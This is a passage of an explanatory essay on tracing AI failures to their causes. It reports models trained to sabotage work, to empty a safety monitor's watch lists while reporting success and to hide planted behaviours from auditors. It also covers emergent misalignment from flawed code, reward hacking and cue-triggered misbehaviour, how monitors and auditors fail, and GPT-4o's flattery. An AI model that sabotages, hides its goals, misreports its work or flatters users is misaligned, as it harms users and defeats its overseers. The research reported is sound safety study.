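Models can learn this shortcut. Xu and Gao trained two small language models as judges on the ALFAgent answers, and both scored at least 99.7 per cent on runs they had not seen, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, the trained judges' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had received no such training, fell by 4 and 9 points. These two models had relied on the content of the reasoning rather than on where it stopped,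 but they had found fewer than 60 per cent of the errors even before the change. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out runs by single agents such as ALFAgent because attribution on them is "nearly saturated", a judgement that may partly reflect the shortcuts.

Planted errors can give a misleading picture of how well an auditor finds natural ones. AFTraj, another set of failed runs, contains 108 planted errors and 55 failures that agents produced on their own. A word-counting classifier and GPT-4.1 each got 82 of the 163 right. But the classifier found 66 per cent of the planted errors and 20 per cent of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48 and 55 per cent respectively. The two look equally good by their totals, but only GPT-4.1 would be much use after a real accident. The natural failures also came mostly from different kinds of task than the planted ones, so the origin of the errors may not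 explain the whole gap.

The scoring rule also matters. On a third test, Aegis, the judge must list every agent that made an error. Accusing every agent scored 49.2 per cent on a common measure that gives partial credit, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.0 per cent. When Xu and Gao counted only exactly correct lists, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7 per cent and accusing every agent scored 1.5 per cent. According to Du and Chen, AI judges also name a culprit when the failure was a genuine accident.

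The planted errors in *Who&When Pro* also show that locating a fault is different from attributing it. *Who&When Pro* makes an agent fail by inserting an instruction into its prompt at a chosen step, so a person caused the error on purpose. Yet a judge gets full marks for answering, for example, that the agent invented a fact at step 12. That answer makes the error look like something the agent did by itself, and the judge never has to report that someone told the agent to make it.

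### Searching for a hidden behaviour

Auditing games come closer to attribution because the auditor examines a model rather than a single failed run. For their 2025 game, Marks and colleagues planted the hidden objective partly by training the model on documents that described it. A team that found those documents in the training data had found a source of the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself, though it could not tell from the documents who had added them or why.

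Anthropic then built agents to do similar work. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that writes tests for particular behaviours, and 88 per cent of its tests measured the intended behaviour. Another, developed for Anthropic's assessment of the Claude 4 models, searched for worrying behaviours through conversation alone and found 7 of the 10 that researchers had planted in test models. Neither figure measures whether the agents can tell where a behaviour came from.

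*AuditBench* is the largest experiment of this kind. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some copies learned from example conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described a model with it. At first the models often admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to confess. They made two versions of each model, one using a weaker method and one using a stronger method, for a total of 56 models.

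The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in 2025. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. This rule is generous, because ten different explanations from an auditor would not help a court much. The success rates below are averages over all 56 models.

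| What the agent had in addition to chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| A tool that makes the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A tool that makes the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| A tool that supplies the opening words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
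| A tool that alters the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require access to the model's internals. They get the model to respond outside its usual role, where its training not to confess has less effect. A helper model also writes the many different inputs these tools need. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques worked no better than chat, and in two thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the agent never used it.

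Access to the internals helped only with the easier targets. On models that had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone. Sometimes the tools provided the right evidence but the agent failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the test answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

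This may differ from the result of the game by Marks and colleagues, where more access went with success, because the successful teams had human expertise and the training data, and the *AuditBench* agent had neither. No tool in *AuditBench* searches training records, which are the most direct evidence of where a behaviour came from. The two experiments suggest that access to the training records helps an auditor more than access to the weights, although neither was designed to compare them.

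The agent's success also depended heavily on how the behaviour got into the model. Across all tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3 per cent of its attempts with the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent with the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. With the hardest type, no tool improved on chat by more than about two points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours learned in ordinary training may be more spread out inside a model than planted ones, and so harder to find. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5, however, would probably do better.

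An interrogator that simply asks a model for its motives, as the Etzionis' AI Guardian might, can also be misled by false confessions. A tool meant to make models more honest often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditing agent followed up these confessions and neglected better leads.

The agent got full marks for naming the behaviour, without having to identify its origin. If it had examined the loan programs, it would have correctly reported that both model B and model C penalise applicants from black neighbourhoods. Some of its tools did produce clues about training. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the agent made this model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because it had seen such users in its training examples. This gave the agent evidence about training data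 it could not see.

*AuditBench* could support a test of attribution. Sheshadri and colleagues know which models learned from documents and which from conversations, so they could ask the agent to tell them apart. They would need further models to test whether it can recognise an accident, because people planted all 14 behaviours on purpose and an auditor that always answered "deliberate design" would always be right.

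### Error or sabotage

Treutlein and colleagues set a task closer to a question of intent. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. A human auditor received the automated auditor's reports and transcripts and had to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, and put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company above 97 per cent. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right once in 32 attempts, so luck is a possible but unlikely explanation.

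The automated auditor was much less successful by itself. Its summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of them. The harmless versions also behaved oddly sometimes, so their average scores were close to those of the other two saboteurs. The human found the missing evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. He could do this in two hours only because the automated auditor had produced and ranked them.

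Separate measurements of the same five models show why intent is hard to infer from bad work. When Treutlein and colleagues had a language model look for any flaw that might indicate sabotage, it found some even in the harmless versions' responses. When they restricted the search to clear signs, such as destructive actions that no mistake could explain or a stated wish to do harm, it found none in the harmless versions. One saboteur had to stop a program that monitors AI systems for dangerous behaviour from running out of memory. It emptied the program's lists of things to look for and reported that the problem was solved. A lazy or confused model might do the same. The evidence is much stronger when a model also writes that its hidden goal is to sabotage the company, as another saboteur did in its reasoning.

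These saboteurs were easy cases, because Treutlein and colleagues did not train them to hide. The human auditor also did not have to explain how the models had become saboteurs. All three had learned from transcripts produced by a model instructed to sabotage, and one had also learned from documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing the company behave unethically. An investigator who knew only that the models were hostile could not have told whether an employee had deliberately made them hostile or the hostility had emerged from ordinary training.

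### Repair without a cause

AI auditors can also help a company that only wants its system to work again. Deng and colleagues passed DeFA's diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a program that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. The agent's accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's usual procedure. A diagnosis evidently does not have to be complete to be useful, since DeFA had named the wrong kind of error more often than the right one when tested on planted errors.

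A successful repair also doesn't necessarily show what caused the problem. An engineer could end the discrimination in the bank's models B and C by giving 20 points back to every applicant from a mostly black neighbourhood. This repair works equally well on both models, so its success is no evidence about whether a programmer wrote the penalty or the program learned it. If the engineer overwrites the old version without keeping a copy, she may also destroy evidence of the cause.

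### Overseers that make the same mistakes

Several AI overseers should catch more faults than one, provided that they miss different faults. Suppose each of three overseers misses 20 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.8 per cent of faults (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same faults, the figure stays at 20 per cent, and the second and third overseers make the audit seem more reliable without catching anything new.

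In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues measured how much language models' mistakes overlap, correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, much as kappa corrects for chance. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A judge can therefore be biased even if it has no interests of its own, which weakens the Etzionis' argument that AI Guardians would be more trustworthy than human inspectors because they lack such interests. This matters in practice because developers often use their own models as judges. Treutlein and colleagues' search for flaws, for instance, used one of the two harmless versions as the judge, so that model graded itself and four closely related models.

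One reply is to choose overseers that differ. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* offers some support. The best judge was right 90.9 per cent of the time about whether a phone agent had completed its task. In the cases that nearly every method got wrong, judges based on one language model tended to reject successful runs, and judges based on another tended to accept failed ones. A company that used both would see them disagree, but someone would still have to decide which was right. The benchmark also tested only whether judges could notice a failure, not whether they could explain it.

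### Overseers weaker than the system they examine

People may have to rely on a weaker system to examine a stronger one, because the strongest systems are the ones they trust least. Engels and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) by treating oversight as a contest and rating the players as in chess. On this scale, if one player is rated D points below the other, the expected chance that the weaker player wins is

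1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

so a player 400 points behind should win about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues estimated how an overseer would fare against a system that was 400 points ahead in general ability, even with the help of intermediate overseers, each checking the next stronger one. The estimated chance of success was 51.7 per cent in a debate and 10.0 per cent when the overseer had to find a backdoor hidden in code. The second task has more in common with attribution. These are results from games and a mathematical model, and they assume an opponent that is trying to win. A loan program with a postcode penalty is not trying to do anything to its auditor.

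A weak overseer can also be useful if its evidence is easy to check, and it can help an investigator more than a strong overseer that gives only a conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues observed that their agent found it harder to think of the right explanation than to verify one. In the sabotage experiment, the automated auditor's overall verdict was unreliable, but it pointed to individual transcripts that a person could read and judge in minutes.

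### The regress of overseers

An AI overseer may blame the wrong agent because its developers made an error, because they wanted it to protect a certain company, or because it learned something nobody intended. Someone has to find out which, but if a second AI system investigates, its verdict can be wrong for the same reasons.

The trained judges that Xu and Gao studied failed because of both a human choice of data and learning, as did the program that ran to the right in CoinRun. The judges' errors look like emergent decisions because they had learned to rely on where the reasoning stops, which nobody intended. But they learned this because the people who made the training data had, without noticing, removed the reasoning after every error.

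Xu and Gao discovered this without a more powerful AI system. They suspected a shortcut, used a word count and a one-line rule to confirm that it existed, and then changed the logs to see whether the judges depended on it. People can repeat and fully understand each step. The regress ends when a check no longer depends on trusting another overseer, just as an accountant can check a computer's sum without understanding its processor.

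Experimenters who plant an error know the right answer, so they can measure how often an AI overseer is wrong and use it accordingly, even if nobody can explain its mistakes. After a real accident, nobody has a known answer to check the overseer against, and the AFTraj results show that its record on planted errors may not be a good guide to its performance on natural ones. Its verdict then has to rest on evidence that people can verify for themselves, including evidence from the audited system's training if the verdict is about where a behaviour came from.

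## Tracing a behaviour back to its training

Researchers who train a model themselves know what went into it, so they can check whether an explanation of its behaviour is correct. They can also change one part of the training and see whether the behaviour goes away, which investigators can rarely do after a real accident.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known experiment of this kind is reported in *Emergent misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset. The dataset contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them.

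The model learned to write insecure code, but it also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, although its training data contained no such answers. On eight test questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning roughly malicious or harmful.

Betley and colleagues also trained one model on secure code and another on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Neither model showed the same effect, so neither fine-tuning nor flawed code alone was enough to cause it. It seems to matter that the assistant in the examples was harming people who trusted it.

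In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about eight other subjects, including law and car maintenance. Training on correct advice did not produce it. They also rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for giving wrong answers, which also made it broadly misaligned. Because a reward is only a number, this model could not have picked up malice from the wording of example answers.

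The size of the effect varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight openly available models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, before and after. They expressed each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse:

change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

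If a model's deceptive answers rise from 50 to 70 per cent, it scores 0.4. The average score across all behaviours and datasets was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, possibly because the fine-tuning method left much of Qwen's unusual architecture untouched. Models trained on harmless answers to the same prompts barely changed. Ministral also lost almost seven points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect reduced ability rather than malicious behaviour. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so chance may explain some of the differences.

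An overall rate can also hide the behaviour an investigator cares about. Fine-tuning on insecure code had no measurable average effect on the eight models' answers to Betley's eight questions, but it raised their average discrimination score by 0.18. Many pairs of fine-tuned models had identical rates on those questions, but in 68 per cent of these pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. A court examining a discriminatory loan program would therefore need a test for discrimination, because a general test of good conduct might miss it.

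### Cheating that spread

Reward hacking can similarly spread into wider misconduct. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's real training process. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be better behaved than it was, and sabotage code. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but did not develop the wider misconduct, much as in Betley's educational control.

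Wang and colleagues got a milder result when they trained a model to cheat on real programming problems. The model scored zero on their main test of misalignment, but it deceived people and undermined oversight more often than before the training.

People caused the misbehaviour in these experiments, but nobody specified it. If Betley and colleagues had chosen secure code, the model would not have praised Nazis, so their choice of data has a degree of responsibility of 1 on the Chockler–Halpern scale. The praise was still an emergent decision, because none of the examples contained it. An auditor could not infer motive from the 6,000 examples or from the bank's training log, because a careless engineer, a saboteur or a researcher could have chosen the same examples.

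A company that trained a model on flawed code in 2024 could plausibly argue that no competent team would have expected political extremism to result. That argument has become much weaker since 2025 because several groups have reported this effect. Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritise checking the data they use near the end of training.

### Misbehaviour behind a cue

Real datasets usually contain a little bad material among a lot of good. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) imitated this by mixing the insecure code with harmless conversations in different proportions. They then asked ordinary questions twice, once plainly and once with an instruction to format the answer as Python text.

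| Model | Share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, plain question | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Models trained on data with as little as 5 per cent insecure code still misbehaved when the question contained the cue. In another experiment, every fish recipe in the training data included a poisonous ingredient and all other recipes were safe. A version of GPT-4o trained on this data, with one recipe in five poisonous, gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when someone was bored on a fishing trip, but never when they were bored on a road trip.

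These results cast doubt on earlier reports that the problem is easy to fix. Wang and colleagues found that training a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to make it behave on their tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on up to 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code and could still bring the misbehaviour back with a cue. They also retested one of Betley's controls and found that GPT-4.1 trained on the "educational" insecure code misbehaved when the test questions resembled its training prompts. The control had therefore behaved well only on the questions that Betley and colleagues asked.

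A cue that triggers a fault makes the fault harder to find, but once an auditor has found the cue, it can indicate where the fault came from. A model that turns malicious when asked for Python text probably learned this from code, so its owner can search the code in the training data first. The evidence is weaker when developers have used Anthropic's remedy of presenting the bad behaviour as acceptable during training. In several of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, instructions similar in form to those used in training but opposite in meaning also triggered the misbehaviour, and an auditor might misread such a cue.

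### Estimating which examples mattered

To measure how much one training example contributed to a behaviour, an investigator could remove it, train the model again and compare the results. For a dataset of a million examples, she would have to do this a million times. An influence function estimates the outcome without any retraining. For the bank's loan program, she would proceed as follows:

1. Choose a measure of the behaviour, such as the probability that the program refuses a certain applicant.
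2. Calculate how a small increase in each weight would change that probability. Call this list of numbers b.
3. For each past decision in the training data, calculate how training on it would push each weight. Call this list e.
4. Correct for the fact that some changes to the weights affect the program's overall training error far more than others. A table called the Hessian, H, records how sharply the error curves as the weights change.
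5. Combine the three:

influence = bᵀ H⁻¹ e.

A large positive result means the example made the refusal more likely. Suppose the program has only two weights, the investigator skips the correction, and b is (3, 1). A past decision that changes the weights by (2, 1) has an influence of 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. One that changes them by (−1, 2) has an influence of 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1, so it made the refusal slightly less likely.

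The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so it is far too large to compute in full for a language model. Practical methods approximate it or leave it out. The formula also assumes that training stopped at a point where no small change to the weights would lower the error, and developers rarely train neural networks that far.

Even the approximations can be slow. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples, not counting the work on the Hessian. At that rate, a million examples would take about 13 days. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end processors by leaving out the Hessian and using only the last four blocks of the model's layers. The largest demonstration so far seems to be in *LoRIF*, where Li, Le and colleagues (2026) applied influence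 functions to a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Their demonstration did not cover pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from billions or trillions of words and word fragments.

Developers can make tracing less work by recording the necessary numbers during training. According to *Traceprop* (2026), preparing to trace a finished model takes one or two extra passes through the training data, which is often more work than the fine-tuning itself. The paper's method records the numbers during training instead and, for a model with a billion weights, adds a quarter as much overhead as the best existing tool.

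In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions identify the right training examples. They trained one model on a full text and another on the same text without the sentences that contained a certain pattern or fact. They then took the questions that only the first model answered correctly and checked whether influence functions traced its answers to the removed sentences.

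For one grammatical pattern, as in "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten top-ranked training sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was only 30 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for an ordinary keyword search. For facts, such as which country a city is the capital of, the figure was at most 35 per cent. Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, a sentence about a boy hurting his knee could help a model learn how "the boy hurt himself" works. The models were small and old-fashioned, so larger ones may give different results.

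Reddy and colleagues asked whether the same kind of calculation could link insecure code to the unrelated harm that follows from training on it. They scored 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 similar secure ones by how closely each one's push on the weights resembled the push from the misaligned model's harmful answers. A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5 per cent of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4 per cent of the time in a Qwen model, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The link was detectable in both models, but in the Qwen model it was much too weak to single out individual examples.

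Influence functions can also find training examples that match the topic of an answer rather than examples that explain what is wrong with it. A model that Kowal and colleagues trained advised someone who wanted revenge to buy a weapon, and its answer mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Influence functions traced the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Kowal and colleagues then replaced the answer in the calculation with a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to evil behaviour. This version found examples about conspiracy theories and crime, which are more plausible sources of the malice.

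The choice of method matters in a dispute because two respectable methods can trace the same behaviour to different training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. If the bank traced its refusals to harmless records, the plaintiffs should ask which other methods it had tried.

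### Comparing a model before and after

An investigator who suspects a certain stage of training can compare the versions of the model saved before and after it. Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and copies fine-tuned on wrong advice. They ran all the models on the same prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to break the models' activations down into 2.1 million features. They then picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.

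A feature can become more active without causing misbehaviour, so the researchers tested the candidates by intervention. They artificially strengthened each one in the original model to see whether the model began to misbehave, and weakened the most promising ones in the misaligned models to see whether those models improved. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects. To interpret these, they looked at the texts that activated each one most. The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm.

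This suggests how a narrow fault becomes a broad one. During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on harmful advice could then strengthen a character who would give such advice, along with that character's other habits. On this account, the fine-tuning strengthened malice that the model had already learned from other people's writing, so the causes also include the people who wrote and collected the pre-training data.

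*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) searches for pre-training documents that activate the harmful features, then fine-tunes models on them to test whether they cause misalignment. The models' real pre-training data is not public, so the paper searches a substitute collection. It can therefore find the kind of text that might be responsible, but not the actual documents.

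Comparing versions can reveal a change before behavioural tests do. The toxic persona became more active even when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. It was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat on programming problems. Later findings by Dubiński and colleagues suggest that some of these apparently well-behaved models may have been misaligned only when a cue was present.

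Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had prompts that reliably produced it, and the fine-tuning was too short to change much else. After months of varied training, thousands of features may have changed for reasons unrelated to the misbehaviour. The method also requires the earlier version of the model, which an outside investigator can obtain only if the company kept it.

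### Training again without the suspected cause

Removing the suspected data and training again gives the strongest evidence, because it shows what happens without the data instead of estimating it. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used this method to check influence scores. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion weights, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 per cent of its answers to test questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples, chosen in different ways, and trained twelve models for each choice, varying the random starting point and the order of the data.

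Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores reduced misalignment to about 40 per cent, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55 per cent, so the scores did reflect how much the examples affected misalignment. But the model was nearly as misaligned without the highest-scoring examples as before, so the cause was spread across the dataset. Training on 5 per cent of the examples could produce as much misalignment as training on all of them.

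The most influential examples also differed between models, so an investigator should calculate the scores on the model that caused the harm, not on a substitute that takes less compute.

Data that influences a model's behaviour can look harmless. Reddy and colleagues scored their 939,343 training examples by how closely each one's effect on the weights resembled that of unsafe answers, then removed the top 20 per cent. Models trained on the rest were harder to attack, and the success rate of one standard attack fell by up to 22 per cent. The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic word problems. A developer could read such examples carefully and find nothing wrong with them, so it is hard to call their inclusion an error.

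Retraining can give a misleading result when the model could have learned the same thing from several sources. Sindlinger and colleagues' main model learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts it had a fair chance to learn from Wikipedia. They removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of each fact, and many of those that mentioned only one, then trained a new model. The new model lost only 261 of the facts the first had learned. The rest may have survived through indirect evidence or lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test. The bank's interchangeable proxies for race pose the same problem, since removing postcodes alone would not end the discrimination.

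Removing part of a cause can make the effect worse. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' tests, a model whose training data contained a moderate share of insecure code misbehaved more on one question than models with a larger share. An investigator should therefore try removing different amounts of the suspected data. She can also replace the bad answers with good answers to the same questions, as Wang and colleagues did, to keep the amount of training the same.

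The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 hours of processor time on models with a few hundred million weights at most. *dattri-LLM* (2026) compares influence scores with the results of retraining on models of up to 7 billion weights. Li and colleagues worked with models ten times that size, but without retraining. A company can usually repeat a short fine-tuning stage several times, but it can hardly repeat the whole training of its most advanced model. For behaviour that began in pre-training, investigators will mostly have to rely on estimates or on experiments with smaller models.

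### Written reasoning and activations

A model's chain of thought is much easier to examine than its training. Before Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for wrong answers, its chain of thought often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. Afterwards, the model sometimes described itself there as another character, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy". Models rewarded for correct answers did this much less often. These results matched the evidence from GPT-4o's activations, which makes both kinds of evidence more credible.

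But the misaligned models mentioned such characters only some of the time, so an innocent-looking chain of thought does not show that a model is aligned. An incriminating one is better evidence, but mainly of how the model is acting. A model has no record of its own training, so if it writes that its developers made it malicious, it may be guessing. The false confessions in *AuditBench* show how badly such guesses can mislead an auditor.

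Written reasoning may also become less useful as models advance. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, had become harder to monitor. Investigators of such a model will need to rely more on its activations, logs and training records.

An advantage of activations is that researchers can alter them and observe the effect. If weakening a feature makes a misaligned model behave well, the feature evidently contributes to the misbehaviour, whatever the model writes about itself. Making an aligned model misbehave by strengthening a feature is weaker evidence, because it shows that the feature can cause misbehaviour but the original misbehaviour may have had another cause. Feature names are also interpretations. Wang and colleagues chose "toxic persona" after reading examples, with help from another language model, and someone else might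 have named the feature differently.

Activations are also evidence about the model as it is now, not about how it came to be that way. If models B and C have identical files, for example, their activations are identical for every applicant.

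## Four investigations that named a cause

Investigators of real failures work mainly from logs, version histories and whatever training records exist. These were enough to name a cause in the four cases below, but only one investigation was independent of the company whose system had failed.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

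The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash. Early suspicion fell on a setting that people had chosen. According to the broadcaster KQED, the board said in its preliminary report that the car detected the woman about six seconds before hitting her but did not slow down because its built-in emergency braking was off.

For its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the board had much more evidence. Uber supplied the driving system's data and a playback of what the sensors had detected. The investigators also had video of the road and the operator, data from Volvo's own control modules, and the operator's phone and video-streaming records. They reconstructed how the system had classified the woman:

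| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
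| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. That mistake need not have been fatal, since anything moving steadily across a road is dangerous. But Uber had designed the system to discard an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. Her classification kept changing, so the system could not work out that she was walking towards the car's lane. Uber also had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

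When the system finally recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back its brakes for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. Uber wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms and relied on the operator to step in, but the system gave her no warning during that second. Afterwards, it was allowed to brake hard only if this would avoid the crash altogether, and its limit was 7 metres per second squared. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22.3 metres from the woman when the emergency began, travelling at 19.3 metres per second. To stop in that distance, it had to slow down at

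19.3² / (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 metres per second squared.

This is above Uber's limit but below the maximum of about 9 that the local police calculated for the car on that road. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a lower speed.

The operator told investigators she had been using the tablet for reporting unusual events. The tablet's log showed no such activity, and the streaming records showed that a television programme played on her phone throughout the trip. In the video, she looked down for about five of the last six seconds.

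Several tests examined what could have prevented the crash. Police returned to the road at night and found that a driver could see a stand-in for the woman from 637 feet away. The board concluded from this and the road layout that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own emergency braking switched on. Uber had disabled that braking during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. The simulated car missed the woman in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, obtained similar results with a crash dummy.

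Uber ran its own simulation with newer software, which started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber had changed several things at once, so the simulation does not show which change would have been enough.

The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed three failures by Uber as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators, and not guarding against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It also listed the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board included the design faults in its findings as risks that Uber failed to manage.

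The operator's distraction and the disabled Volvo brakes would probably both score 1 on the Chockler–Halpern scale, because changing either one alone would probably have saved the woman. The scale gives no reason to put the operator first. Someone looking for the easiest cause to remove might have started with the brakes.

The board did not explain why the system kept changing its classification or trace the errors to any training data, although recognising objects is probably the part of such a system that depends most on learning. It could still name several human errors because it treated the misclassifications as a limitation that Uber should have expected and guarded against.

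Outsiders can check much of this because the board published its supporting material, but the board still depended on Uber for the most important data. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists three members of the group that examined the driving system: an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and an adviser from Volvo. Data from Volvo's modules independently confirmed the car's movements but could not confirm how Uber's software had classified the woman.

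### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT wrote some that celebrated hunger. OpenAI changed the system prompt that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

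OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had combined several changes, including changes to the use of feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

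An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 10 points and a flattering one 8, while the users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings count for 10 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 9.5 to 8.1. If they count for 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 8.4 to 8.0. Training then encourages flattery, although only the weights have changed.

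OpenAI knew what it had changed and when, which narrowed the search. Restoring the old version gave users a more balanced model again, so the update as a whole was evidently responsible, but the rollback does not show which part of the update caused the problem. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial by itself, so the cause may be a combination of changes. Completely separating the effects of three changes would require training eight versions, one for each combination of changes included and left out. OpenAI reported no such comparison and called its explanation an early assessment.

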